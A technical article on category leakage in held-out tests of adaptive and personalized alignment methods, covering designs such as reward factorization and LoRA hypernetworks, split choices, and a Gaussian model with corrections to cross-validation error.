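# Leakage through correlated categories in held-out tests of adaptive alignment methods

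## What it means to test an alignment method on unseen users, groups or tasks

An adaptive alignment method adjusts a language model's behaviour to a particular user, group or task, using a few examples, a history or a short description. Researchers usually want to claim that their method will work for users, groups or tasks absent from its training data. To support this claim, they run a held-out test, in which they exclude some categories (the users, groups or tasks the method adapts to) from training and then measure how well the method works for them. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the excluded categories differ from those used in training.

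Suppose a method's training data include the survey answers of American Liberals, and its test is to predict the answers of Democrats. These groups overlap heavily, even though their labels differ. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that 59% of Democrats call themselves liberal. Democrats make up 27% of US adults and liberals 28%, so about 16% of adults are both, which is more than half of either group. Similarly, *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology* (Borelli, 2026) reports that 60% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents in a Pew Research Center survey place themselves on the liberal side of an 11-point scale. Because the training data already represent much of the test group, a good score on Democrats is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a group without such overlap.

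The example comes from *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), which tested its method on 22 US demographic groups, with Liberal and Democrat as separate groups. The overlap between them was probably somewhat smaller in the paper's survey data than in Gallup's figure, because the data are older and the liberal share of Democrats has been rising. In a survey of this kind, each respondent has both a party and an ideology, so a liberal Democrat's answer goes into both groups' averages.

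In machine learning, *data leakage* is any route by which information about the test reaches a model during training and raises its score above what it would get on fresh data. The standard example is a test question that also appears in the training set. Leakage is harder to spot when a method is trained on Liberals and tested on Democrats, because no training row is labeled "Democrat" and a search for duplicate groups would find nothing. Whether this leakage is a problem depends on the claim being tested, and it does no harm if the method is meant only for groups much like those in training.

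### Why adapt a model at all

Ordinary preference training starts from *preference pairs*. Each consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response a person preferred. From many such pairs developers train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. The usual link between the numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

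P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is a point higher, that response has a 73% chance. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

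Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that standard RLHF fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons. Suppose 70% of users like short answers and 30% like long ones. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85 in favour of short answers, and a language model that maximizes this reward will give short answers to everyone. Some pipelines discard minority preferences before training, by taking a majority vote on each pair. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that one of the eight simulated users in a dataset agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs, so the vote gives the wrong label for that user about two-thirds of the time.

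Training a separate reward model for each person would take thousands of comparisons per user, according to Shenfeld and colleagues, and few people would answer that many questions to set up a chatbot. Adaptive methods therefore learn what they can from other people and need only a small amount of data from the new user. This makes them practical, but it also makes their test scores sensitive to how closely the new user resembles the earlier ones.

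### Four designs

In Group Preference Optimization, Zhao and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate network to predict a group's survey answers, meaning the share of the group that chose each option. For each training group, they show the network a random part of the answers, have it predict the rest, and then correct it. This is *meta-learning*, which means training on many small problems so that the model gets better at learning a new one from little data. At test time, the network receives 15 or 20 *context examples*, the labelled examples that a method receives from a new category before its test, and predicts the new group's remaining answers with no further training. In the main experiments the network never receives the group's name, so its predictions are based only on the group's context examples and patterns learned from the training groups.

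Other researchers build each user's reward model as a weighted sum of shared components. In LoRe, the method that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, propose, user i has the reward

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂R₂(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y)

where the B components R are common to everyone and the weights w, which are never negative and add up to one, belong to the user. Training learns the components and the training users' weights together. For a new user the method freezes the components and fits only the weights, which takes far less data. If one component tracked brevity and another warmth, a new user might come out at 0.8 and 0.2, though the learned components carry no such labels. Shenfeld and colleagues use the same kind of sum and choose each question so as to reduce the uncertainty about the weights, which brings the number of questions down to between 10 and 20. Cai, Li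 and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, add meta-learning, to find starting weights from which a step or two of fitting is enough. In all of these a new user can only receive a reward that the shared components can express. If the training data contain no trace of some taste, reweighting is unlikely to produce it.

A third approach generates model weights directly. It relies on LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which is different from LoRe), which keeps a model's weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product BA of two much smaller matrices. Together, B and A are called an "adapter", which developers normally obtain by fine-tuning on a user's data. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead train a second network, a hypernetwork, to produce the adapter in a single pass. Its input is a text profile containing a summary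 of the user's history and the past items most relevant to the current request, which a text encoder turns into a vector. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to mobile phones, where fine-tuning takes too many computing resources. The method depends on new users having traits similar to those of the training users, or somewhere between them, and they expect it to serve an "iconoclastic" user badly.

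The simplest way to adapt a model to a user is to put the user's history in the prompt. Dong and colleagues, for example, retrieve the three past comparisons whose prompts are closest to the current one and place them before the question. An off-the-shelf model used this way has no training users, so there is nobody to hold out. Fine-tuning the model to make better use of such histories does introduce training users. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, fine-tune with meta-learning across synthetic users, placing a few of each user's labelled preferences in the prompt. They note that N two-way choices can distinguish at most 2ᴺ kinds of user. Ten choices therefore separate at most 1,024 kinds, and anything else the model assumes about a new user must come from elsewhere, mostly from earlier training.

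### The usual test, step by step

A predictor's score on its training data is a poor guide to how it will do later, so researchers score it on other data. In *cross-validation*, they split the data into parts, train on all but one, score on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. For an adaptive method, they split the data by category, keeping each category whole. Each held-out category must then be split again, because the method needs to see a little of its data before being scored on the rest.

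Bose and colleagues ran a typical version on PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on their conversations with 21 language models:

1. They drop participants with fewer than six conversations and divide the rest at random into 643 "seen" and 643 "unseen" users.
2. They divide each user's data in half, one half for fitting and one for scoring.
3. They train the shared components, and the seen users' weights, on the seen users' fitting halves.
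4. For each unseen user they fit new weights on that user's fitting half, with the components frozen. The unseen users have fewer than four examples each on average.
5. They take the scoring halves and count how often the fitted reward is higher for the response that the user actually chose. Guessing would get 50%.

They repeat the whole procedure 20 times with new random divisions and report the average. (Strictly this is repeated random splitting rather than cross-validation, since nothing guarantees each user exactly one turn in the test.)

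The same procedure applies to other kinds of category. Zhao and colleagues train on 40%, 60% or 80% of their demographic groups and test on the rest. For tasks, a researcher might train on summarization and question answering and test on translation. Meta-learning papers tend to call every category a "task", including users.

Step 2 prevents ordinary data leakage, where part of the score comes from pairs the method has already fitted. It doesn't address resemblance between users, which enters at step 1. Randomly splitting one pool of people tends to put similar people on both sides. Repeating the split 20 times averages over the random variation between splits but doesn't change the pool.

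### Seen and unseen accuracy

The procedure yields two scores, and they answer different questions. Bose and colleagues call them seen accuracy and unseen accuracy.

| | Data for fitting | Data for scoring | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen users | Train the shared components and these users' own weights | New response pairs from the same users | Seen accuracy: new answers from a seen user |
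| Unseen users | Fit these users' weights only | New response pairs from the same users | Unseen accuracy: answers from an unseen user |

A seen user's data helped shape the components themselves, which gives the method an extra chance to fit that person that it doesn't have with an unseen user. The resulting gap can be large. In the PRISM test, PAL, an earlier method that describes each user as a mixture of prototypes, reached 70.8% on seen users and 59.0% on unseen ones. Cai and colleagues later ran PAL on the same dataset and got 61.7% on seen users and 61.4% on unseen ones, so the size of the gap may depend a good deal on the set-up. Still, in the earlier test, the seen-user score alone would have been misleading about how well PAL worked for new users.

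Other papers make the same distinction under different names. LaMP, a widely used benchmark for personalized language models, has two settings, which *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes as a "user split" and a "time split". The user split trains on 100 users and tests on 50 others. The time split trains on users' early histories and tests on what the same users did later. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a time-based protocol for its main experiments, and so measures personalization for existing users. This is sensible for a product whose customers stay for years, but it provides no evidence about new customers.

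In most of this work, "unseen" users are absent from training but provide a few preference examples at test time, as Cai and colleagues state explicitly about theirs. The test questions may also have appeared in training. In the survey experiments of Zhao and colleagues, every group answers the same questionnaire, so the method may have learned other groups' answers to a question before it has to predict a held-out group's answer.

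The 643 unseen users in the PRISM test are a random half of the eligible participants, so they joined the same project and rated the same set of models as the other half. The method's accuracy on them is good evidence of how it would perform on similar participants, but a claim about all future users of a product also covers people the project would never have recruited. Tan and colleagues recognized this difference and tested two sets of unseen users, one chosen at random and the other selected from small, isolated clusters with profiles unlike those of the training population.

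## When resemblance between categories counts as leakage

Whether a score on unseen users supports a claim about other people depends on whether those people resemble the training users as closely as the unseen users do.

*Category leakage* is the inflation of a held-out score caused by the held-out categories being closer to the training categories than the target population is. The *target population* is the set of categories the claim is about, such as all future users of a product. Let S(H) be a trained method's average score on the held-out categories, and S(P) the average it would get on the target population with the same number of context examples. Category leakage is the part of S(H) − S(P) caused by the difference in closeness. The gap can also have other causes. For example, people in the target population may answer less consistently, which makes them harder for any method to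 predict.

The argument that a held-out score is too high has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The claim is about a target population.
2. The held-out categories are closer to the training categories than that population is.
3. The method scores higher on categories that are closer to its training categories.
4. Therefore the held-out score overstates how well the method works on the target population.

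"Closer" here means that the training categories carry more information about the answers the method has to predict. Two users who share an age and a city but disagree about everything are not close in this sense.

The problem is familiar in biology, where researchers test models on molecules closely related to the training molecules. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, count it as leakage when the test data are more similar to the training data than the data in actual use will be.

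### Its place among other kinds of leakage

Some definitions of leakage are too broad to be useful here. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* explains it roughly as testing a model on "the same, or similar, data" as its training data. Taken literally, this definition would count every successful transfer from one user to another as leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, are more precise. They distinguish eight types of leakage under three headings:

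- **Training and test data are not cleanly separate.** The researchers have no test set, process both sets together, choose the model's input features using both, or leave duplicates across the two.
- **The model uses a feature it should not have.** An example is predicting high blood pressure from the fact that a patient takes drugs for it.
- **The test set does not come from the distribution that the claim is about.** The test data may predate the training data, depend on them, or come from a biased sample.

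Category leakage belongs under the last heading. When Liberals are in the training set and Democrats are in the test set, the main problem is *non-independence*, because many of the same respondents contribute to both groups' averages. When all the held-out users come from one country and the claim is about users worldwide, the problem is *sampling bias*. Many tests have both problems. In an exception that matters a great deal for adaptive methods, Kapoor and Narayanan don't count non-independence as leakage if the claim is about data that depend on the training data in the same way.

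Their survey found 22 reviews from 17 fields that reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in all. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Eleven of the 41 reviews report non-independence between training and test data. These totals are lower bounds on the number of affected papers, and they don't give a rate, because the survey collected only reviews that had found errors. The list shows that leakage is common in science, but none of the 30 fields is language-model alignment, so it doesn't show how common leakage is in that literature.

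Duplicated records are easier to define than category leakage, though they can be hard to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", which are training items worded differently from a test item but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found. A researcher could still, in principle, find and delete every duplicate, but the only way to remove the resemblance between Liberals and Democrats is to remove one of the groups.

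Having test answers in the training data is a separate fault. Researchers prevent it by splitting each user's data before fitting. Even then, the method may have learned other users' answers to the test questions. Shenfeld and colleagues guard against this by testing on users and prompts that are not in the training set, but the test users can still have much the same tastes as the training users.

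Leakage differs from ordinary distribution shift in what the researchers claim. Suppose a company tests a method on a fair sample of American users and reports its accuracy for American users. If a buyer then uses the method in Kenya with poor results, the company's score is still sound, because it didn't cover Kenyan users. If the company had claimed that the method works for users everywhere, the same score would be inflated. Kapoor and Narayanan also describe failure on a new population as a limitation related to leakage but distinct from it.

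They also warn that researchers often don't know the dependency structure of their data. In a study of families, researchers can at least draw the family tree. But users' preferences may be correlated through language, profession, age, or the instructions they received as annotators. Splitting users by country doesn't remove the resemblance between, say, programmers in different countries.

### Checking the premises

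Papers on adaptive methods often leave the target population unstated. Bose and colleagues define unseen users as "completely new users with unseen preferences", which establishes that they were absent from training but not which people the result should cover. If the claim is only about more participants like those in the dataset, a random split tests it well and the argument for leakage fails. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state the population, task, organizational setting and AI implementation for which its findings should hold, which would remove much of the ambiguity.

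The need to define the prediction task is greater when data come in nested groups. Liu and Rue (2024), in *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models*, give the example of students in classes, classes in schools and schools in regions. "Predicting a new student's grade" could mean a student in a class already in the data, or one in a new class, a new school or a new region. These tasks are increasingly difficult, and leaving out one student at a time tests only the easiest. Liu and Rue conclude that researchers must define the prediction task before they can evaluate it.

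Researchers with some data from the target population can measure whether the held-out categories really are closer to the training data than the target population is. Joeres and colleagues discuss one measure, the average similarity between each test item and its most similar training item. A researcher could compute this average for the held-out users and for a sample of target users. If the two averages were equal, and the similarity measure reflected preferences, there would be little reason to suspect leakage. (Joeres and colleagues object that this average ignores all but the closest match, and prefer to add up similarity over all pairs.) Without a sample from the target population, researchers have to judge for themselves whether the held-out categories are closer.

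Whether resemblance counts as leakage can be easy to judge in simulated data. Shenfeld and colleagues create 84 users by giving each one two traits, such as a preference for concise responses. There are exactly 84 ways to choose two of seven attributes and a direction for each, which suggests that the pool contains every combination. If so, each user shares a trait with 22 of the other 83, and almost any random split will leave both of a test user's traits well represented in training. The test shows whether the method can recombine familiar traits, which is a real ability, but not whether it works for people whose preferences fall outside the seven attributes.

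The remaining premise, that scores rise with closeness, has strong support in biology. Joeres and colleagues describe models that predict whether two proteins interact. Many did very well on random splits but performed close to chance on proteins unlike those in training. Similarly, models that predict whether a mutation is harmful can get an excellent score by taking a majority vote among other mutations of the same protein, if those are in the training set.

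Other evidence is more mixed. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on the texts most similar to the test questions by a standard measure, excluding duplicates, and its accuracy barely changed, so similarity of topic was evidently not enough to raise it. For personalization, *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compared giving a model the user's own history with giving it a similar user's history on a news-categorization task. The user's own history was better by 3.2 points for users seen in training, but by only 0.65 points for unseen users, too little to establish an advantage. This fits the premise in the extreme case where the test user is also a training user, but it doesn't show how quickly scores fall as users become less alike.

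The premise would be false for a method whose scores stayed the same as test categories became more distant. An off-the-shelf model that reads a user's history in the prompt should come close to meeting this condition, at least with respect to the other users in the study, because it never trained on their data.

### A new customer, a new country and a twin

Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, trains on 90,000 and holds out a random 10,000 to estimate how well the method will work for next month's new customers. Many held-out customers resemble someone in the training set, but if new customers keep arriving from the same population, many of them will too. The resemblance is then harmless because it will still be there when the company uses the method.

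Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, prove that cross-validation is unbiased if the held-out data have the same joint distribution with the remaining data as the future data have with the training data. Correlation alone therefore does not make a test misleading, contrary to what they describe as a common belief. Their proof is for squared error. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, show that the same condition is sufficient for any measure of error, in a framework that includes deep neural networks.

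The condition can stop holding even if the company stays in the same market. A new advertising campaign might attract a different kind of customer, or tastes might change. Rabinowicz and Rosset give the example of data collected from a set of cities at one time and used for predictions about the same cities at another. Whatever made each city distinctive may have changed between those times.

A launch in a new country violates the condition from the start. The held-out customers share a language, a culture and perhaps the same news events with the training customers, but people in the new country may share few of these. A random split of existing customers can't measure the effect of this difference, because every test user comes from the old market. The company would have to hold out whole countries to measure it.

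Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, ran such a test with countries as the categories. They fine-tuned models to predict how 46 countries answered the World Values Survey, then tested them on all eight African countries in the survey and on 11 middle-income countries from several continents. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the predicted and actual shares of each answer are identical. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.650 to 0.881 on the African countries and from 0.657 to 0.890 on the middle-income countries. The fine-tuning data included the questions used in these tests, with other countries' answers.

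If closeness mattered much here, fine-tuning should have helped less on the African test set than on the middle-income set, since the training data contained no African country. Across the seven models tested, the gain on the middle-income set minus the gain on the African set ranged from −0.010 to +0.020, with no consistent sign. This is evidence against a large effect, but the comparison is rough because Nigeria and Morocco are in both test sets, and half of the African countries are in North Africa, where opinion may be closer to that in the Middle East than in Kenya or Zimbabwe.

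As a control in the same study, Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each prompt with a random one. The fine-tuned Llama model still scored 0.826 on the African set, so about three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on naming the right country. This suggests the gains carried over because the model had mostly learned how people in general answer these questions, which helps least where a country's answers are unusual.

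A model with a good average score can also still fail on one country. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned models on survey answers from 12 countries and measured how much of the real variation among respondents the predictions preserved. The most accurate model preserved 70% to 87% of the variation for Western, industrialized countries and 11% for Nigeria. All 12 countries were in the training data, so this wasn't a test on new countries.

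An identical twin is the extreme case of resemblance. Suppose a held-out user has a twin in the training set with nearly the same preferences. The user is new to the method, but copying the twin's answers would give an excellent score. That score would be misleading, because almost nobody in the target population has a twin among the training users. How much such twins inflate the average depends on the share of test users who have one. If the method scores 60% for users without a twin in training and 80% for users with one, the average is 60.2% when 1% of test users have a twin and 80% when all of them do.

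Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in brain scans in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. They predicted age, attention problems and reasoning scores for 563 pairs of twins, first keeping each pair on the same side of the split and then ignoring the pairs. Ignoring them raised the correlation between predicted and true values by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two. In complete datasets, where most participants had no relative in the data, splitting up families raised it by at most 0.02. Repeating 20% of the participants in one dataset had a much larger effect, raising the correlation for attention problems by 0.28 from almost zero.

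Twins are the same age, so a method that copied the twin's age would have predicted age perfectly. The effect was probably small because the researchers used ridge regression, a linear method that fits one set of weights to all participants, which gives a single twin little influence. A method that looks up the most similar training user would benefit more from the leak. The size of the leak depends on the method as well as the split, so a flexible neural network might be affected more than ridge regression was.

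### The objection that transfer is the purpose

Adaptive methods are designed to use similarities between users. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes the aim of personalized alignment as adapting to different preferences "while sharing statistical strength across users". On this view, a test that removes everyone similar to the new user is unfair, because the method needs those similar users to work.

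This is a good objection to using separated splits by default. Joeres and colleagues, who built their software to make such splits, say the results will be "overly pessimistic" if later data resemble the training data. Some ecologists make the same complaint about blocked validation. The random split is the better test for the company that wants to know about next month's customers.

But the objection doesn't hold for a broader claim. If developers say that their method works for any new user, their test split needs to include people with no close match in the training data. A poor result would show that the method needs similar users to work, not that sharing information between users is a mistake. The developers could then either collect more varied data or narrow the claim.

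Spiesberger and colleagues provide an example of how one score can support a narrow claim and not a broad one. They fine-tuned a model on half of MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about stories, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The model really had become better at MuSR problems, including ones it hadn't seen. But its score on TrueDetective, a separate benchmark of detective puzzles, stayed flat, so the result doesn't support a claim about reasoning in general. (The evidence against the broad claim is weaker than it looks, because the model was near chance on TrueDetective to begin with, and a small improvement in reasoning might not have registered.)

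Leakage may raise some methods' scores more than others, so it matters even to researchers who care only about whether a new method beats the alternatives. In a study of civil-war prediction, Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers and found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a much simpler method. After they corrected the errors, the advantage almost disappeared. Those errors were of other kinds, such as filling in missing values using training and test data together, but resemblance between users could also distort comparisons, since some methods exploit it better than others.

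Estimating accuracy for a product that will gain customers in both existing and new markets requires results from both splits. Suppose a method gets 66% on randomly held-out customers and 58% on customers from a country that the developers left out entirely. If 80% of next year's new customers will come from the existing market and the rest from countries about as unfamiliar as the omitted one, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 58, or 64.4%. The 66% figure is right for the existing market, but it is 1.6 points too high for all new customers and 8 points too high for those in the new countries.

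## How correlation between categories lowers the measured error

Correlation between categories improves a held-out score by an amount that depends on the strength of the correlation and on how much the method learns from the new category itself. A simple Gaussian model shows how these two factors interact.

### Relatives in the training set

In this model each category has a single number, its *effect*, which measures how its preferences differ from the average over all categories. For example, it might be how much more a group likes short answers than people in general do. Effects are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance τ². Categories are grouped into clusters. The effects of two categories in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and effects are uncorrelated across clusters.

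Let a₀ be the effect of a held-out category. The training set contains n other categories from the same cluster, called "relatives", with effects a₁ to aₙ. For now, assume that training reveals these effects exactly. The method estimates a₀, and its error is the average squared difference between the estimate and a₀.

Without relatives the best estimate is 0, and the error is τ². With relatives, the best estimate is a multiple of their sum, S = a₁ + … + aₙ, because nothing in the model distinguishes one relative from another. Two quantities determine the multiple:

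Cov(a₀, S) = nρτ²

Var(S) = nτ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The covariance is nρτ² because a₀ has covariance ρτ² with each of the n relatives. The variance of S is the sum of the relatives' n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances among them. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the best multiple, ρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Using it lowers the error by the squared covariance divided by the variance, so the remaining variance v is

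v = τ²(1 − nρ²/(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With τ² = 1 and ρ = 0.8, one relative in training brings the error down to 0.36, and three bring it down to 0.26. For a category from a new cluster it stays at 1. (The case n = 1 is a standard result, which Liu and Rue use to measure how much one data point reveals about another.)

The first relative accounts for most of the reduction in error, because the relatives also resemble each other and so repeat much of the same information. Ten relatives would give an error of 0.22, and no number of them could bring it below τ²(1 − ρ), which is 0.20 here. Removing two of three relatives from training raises the error only from 0.26 to 0.36, so cleaning up a split leaves most of the reduction in place unless it removes every relative.

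Ashton and Sollich (2012), in *Learning curves for multi-task Gaussian process regression*, found the same floor in a richer model, where the categories ("tasks") are whole functions instead of single numbers and every pair has the same correlation ρ. When there were many tasks, the error on each one first fell to about 1 − ρ, even though most tasks had no examples of their own. It fell further only once each task had many examples of its own. In a simulation with 200 tasks, the error curve bent at about 0.11, as the theory predicted.

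### Adding context examples

An adaptive method also receives m context examples from the held-out category. In the model, each is a noisy reading of the effect, yᵢ = a₀ + eᵢ, where the errors eᵢ are independent and have variance σ². The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance, and the precisions of independent pieces of normal information add up. The relatives supply a precision of 1/v and the context examples supply m/σ², so the error becomes

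1/(1/v + m/σ²)

Let σ² = 4, so a single answer is a poor guide to the category. With 15 context examples, the error is 0.153 for a category with one related category in training and 0.211 for a category with none.

| Context examples | Error, no relative in training | Error, one relative in training | Reduction due to the relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.360 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.330 | 59% |
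| 5 | 0.444 | 0.248 | 44% |
| 15 | 0.211 | 0.153 | 27% |
| 50 | 0.074 | 0.065 | 12% |

The advantage shrinks because the relative supplies a fixed amount of information, while the information from context examples grows as more are added. With these values, one relative provides about as much information as seven context examples, which helps a method with two examples a great deal but a method with a hundred very little. Leakage therefore matters most in tests with few context examples, which are also the tests that best demonstrate the strengths of an adaptive method. With four examples, more than the average unseen user had in the PRISM test, leakage would reduce the measured error in this model by 47%.

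The noise level matters as much as the number of examples. If σ² were 1 instead of 4, the reduction with 15 examples would be only 10%. Ashton and Sollich also found that other tasks help less as data accumulate. For very smooth functions, they eventually provide almost no benefit unless the tasks are perfectly correlated.

### When the test has more relatives than the target population

These differences between the two kinds of category lead to category leakage only if the test contains the two kinds in different proportions than the target population does.

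Suppose 86% of the test categories have a relative in training, which is plausible for overlapping survey groups such as Liberals and Democrats, but only 20% of the target population does. With 15 context examples, the two average errors are:

Test: 0.86 × 0.153 + 0.14 × 0.211 = 0.161

Target population: 0.20 × 0.153 + 0.80 × 0.211 = 0.199

The held-out test understates the true error by 0.038, or about a fifth. This gap equals the difference between the two proportions (0.66) times the difference between the two errors (0.057). If 86% of the target population had a relative, as in the test, the gap would be zero, however strong the correlation. Without context examples, the same mixture would give an error of 0.45 in the test and 0.87 in the target population, so the test would understate the true error by about half.

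The apparent size of this reduction in a published result depends on what the researchers score. The errors above are errors in estimating the category's effect, which is close to what a survey test measures when it compares predicted and actual group averages. If researchers instead score predictions of single noisy answers, each error grows by the noise variance of 4. The errors become 4.161 and 4.199, which differ by less than 1%. The test still overstates the method's knowledge of the new categories by just as much, but most of the score is now noise that no method could predict.

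### What the model leaves out

The numbers depend on several simplifications. Real preferences have many dimensions, and two users may agree about length but disagree about politics. Correlations also vary from pair to pair, whereas here they are either 0.8 or zero.

Training doesn't reveal a relative's effect exactly, so the model overestimates leakage by treating that effect as known. If the method had only 15 noisy answers from the relative, the error without context examples would be 0.49 instead of 0.36.

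The calculations above assume that the method weighs its evidence correctly, and this is the assumption most likely to hide a problem. In them, the method detects when a category has no relative in training and falls back on the overall average. Ashton and Sollich similarly give their learner correlations that match the process that generated the data. A real method has to infer from its training data how much weight to give a resemblance, and it can get this wrong.

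Consider a method that always finds the most similar training category and multiplies its effect by 0.8. For a category with a true relative this is the best possible estimate, and the error is 0.36. For a category from a new cluster, the "relative" is unrelated, and copying it adds error:

1 + 0.8² = 1.64

This is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring the training categories and guessing 0.

Context examples reduce the damage but don't remove it. With 15 of them, a method that still relies on the false relative puts a weight of 0.57 on the average of the context examples and 0.43 on the copied estimate. Its error on a category from a new cluster is 0.385, higher than the 0.267 it would get by averaging the 15 examples and ignoring everything learned in training. In the mixture of 86% and 20%, the measured error would be 0.186 and the true error 0.339, a gap about four times as large as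 for a method that relies on a relative only when it has one. A better method might detect that the context examples disagree with the supposed relative, but this is hard when the examples are few and noisy.

Something similar happens in trained models. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) studies models that read a series of input–output pairs and predict the next output. Each task is a different linear relationship between inputs and outputs. For a simplified transformer, the paper derives a formula for the error when the test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks. Part of the error depends on alignment (roughly, whether the test tasks vary in the same directions as the training tasks). Training on more distinct tasks lowered the error when alignment was good but could raise it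 when alignment was poor, probably because the model had learned the training tasks' pattern more thoroughly and relied on it more. The alignment measure also predicted the errors of ordinary, nonlinear transformers, though only on the same kind of synthetic regression problem.

Misplaced reliance can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Adin, Krainski and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic cross-validation in structured models*, simulated 2,000 temperature readings in which readings close in time were strongly correlated. One model predicted temperature from neighbouring readings, and another used a flawed measurement of solar radiation, which drives the temperature. When they left out one reading at a time, the neighbour model was slightly better, with a root mean squared error of 0.34 against 0.35. They then forecast 100 steps ahead, where most of the forecast points had no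 close neighbours in the data. The neighbour model's error rose to 0.80, while the radiation model's was 0.33.

The neighbour model would be the right choice for filling in missing readings, but the leave-one-out test didn't measure how well it would forecast. Similarly, an adaptive method that works by finding similar users could outperform other methods on a random split but do worse than them in a new market, where there may be no similar users to find.

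### Correcting a cross-validation score

Under Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition, cross-validation is unbiased if the held-out data are related to the training data in the same way that future cases will be. If the held-out data are more strongly correlated with the training data than future cases will be, the measured error is usually too low.

Apart from any difference in means, the average squared error of a prediction is the variance of the outcome plus the variance of the prediction, minus twice the covariance between them. Under Rabinowicz and Rosset's assumptions, the two variances are the same in the test and the future case, and only the covariance differs. A prediction that covaries strongly with the test outcomes therefore has a low measured error, but its error rises if the future outcomes are less closely related to the training data.

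They turn this into a correction for linear predictors, which are methods whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes, h₁y₁ + h₂y₂ + … + h_k y_k. Here the y's are the training outcomes and the h's are the weights. The correction, averaged over test points, is

w = 2[Σ hᵢCov(yᵢ, y_test) − Σ hᵢCov(yᵢ, y_future)]

Adding w to the cross-validation error gives an unbiased estimate of the error on future cases. In the Gaussian model with one relative and no context examples, the weight on the relative is 0.8. The relative's covariance is 0.8 with the test category and 0 with a category from a new cluster, so w = 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28. Adding this to the measured 0.36 gives 1.64, which is the error of a method that keeps the 0.8 weight on a false relative. The corrected figure therefore estimates the method's error with its present weights. A method that detects the new cluster and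 changes its weights would have an error of 1.

The formula also shows why the same split can lower the measured error more for one method than for another. Methods tested on the same data share the covariances but differ in their weights, and a method that puts no weight on the related categories needs no correction. Few methods meet that condition. Rabinowicz and Rosset show that even a regression that does not predict cluster effects can be biased, because the clusters in the training data influence its fitted coefficients.

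In one simulation, the true error was 60.0 and the corrected estimates averaged 60.1. Their standard deviation was 12 to 13, so removing the bias did not make any single estimate precise. Another experiment used records of Black Friday purchases, training models on 100 customers to predict what new customers would spend. Ordinary cross-validation split each customer's purchases between the training and test sets, and favoured a model with too many inputs. The model with the best corrected score also did best on 900 other customers. It used only the product category and no information about the buyer, such as age or gender.

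Yuval and Rosset extend the correction to many other measures of error, including the share of wrong answers, for which the bias is twice the extra covariance between predicted and true labels. Most adaptive alignment methods are not linear predictors, and this covariance has no simple formula for a neural network, so Yuval and Rosset estimate it by simulation. They fit a statistical model of the correlations, generate artificial outcomes from it, retrain the network on them, and measure how closely its predictions follow the outcomes. Because repeated retraining takes a lot of computation, they also propose shortcuts, such as refitting only the last layer. They tested this shortcut on a network that detects smiles, trained on about 2,000 photographs of 100 celebrities and evaluated on 900 other people. The correction removed most of the bias, although they expect such shortcuts to underestimate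 the bias in general.

The correction is hard to apply to an adaptive method for two reasons. The first is that context examples come from the new category, so their correlation with the training categories changes when that category's correlation does. The linear formula is valid only if the data used for the prediction have the same distribution in the test and in future use. With 15 context examples in the Gaussian model, the formula would add 0.54 to the error of the method that relies on a false relative, but the true difference is 0.23.

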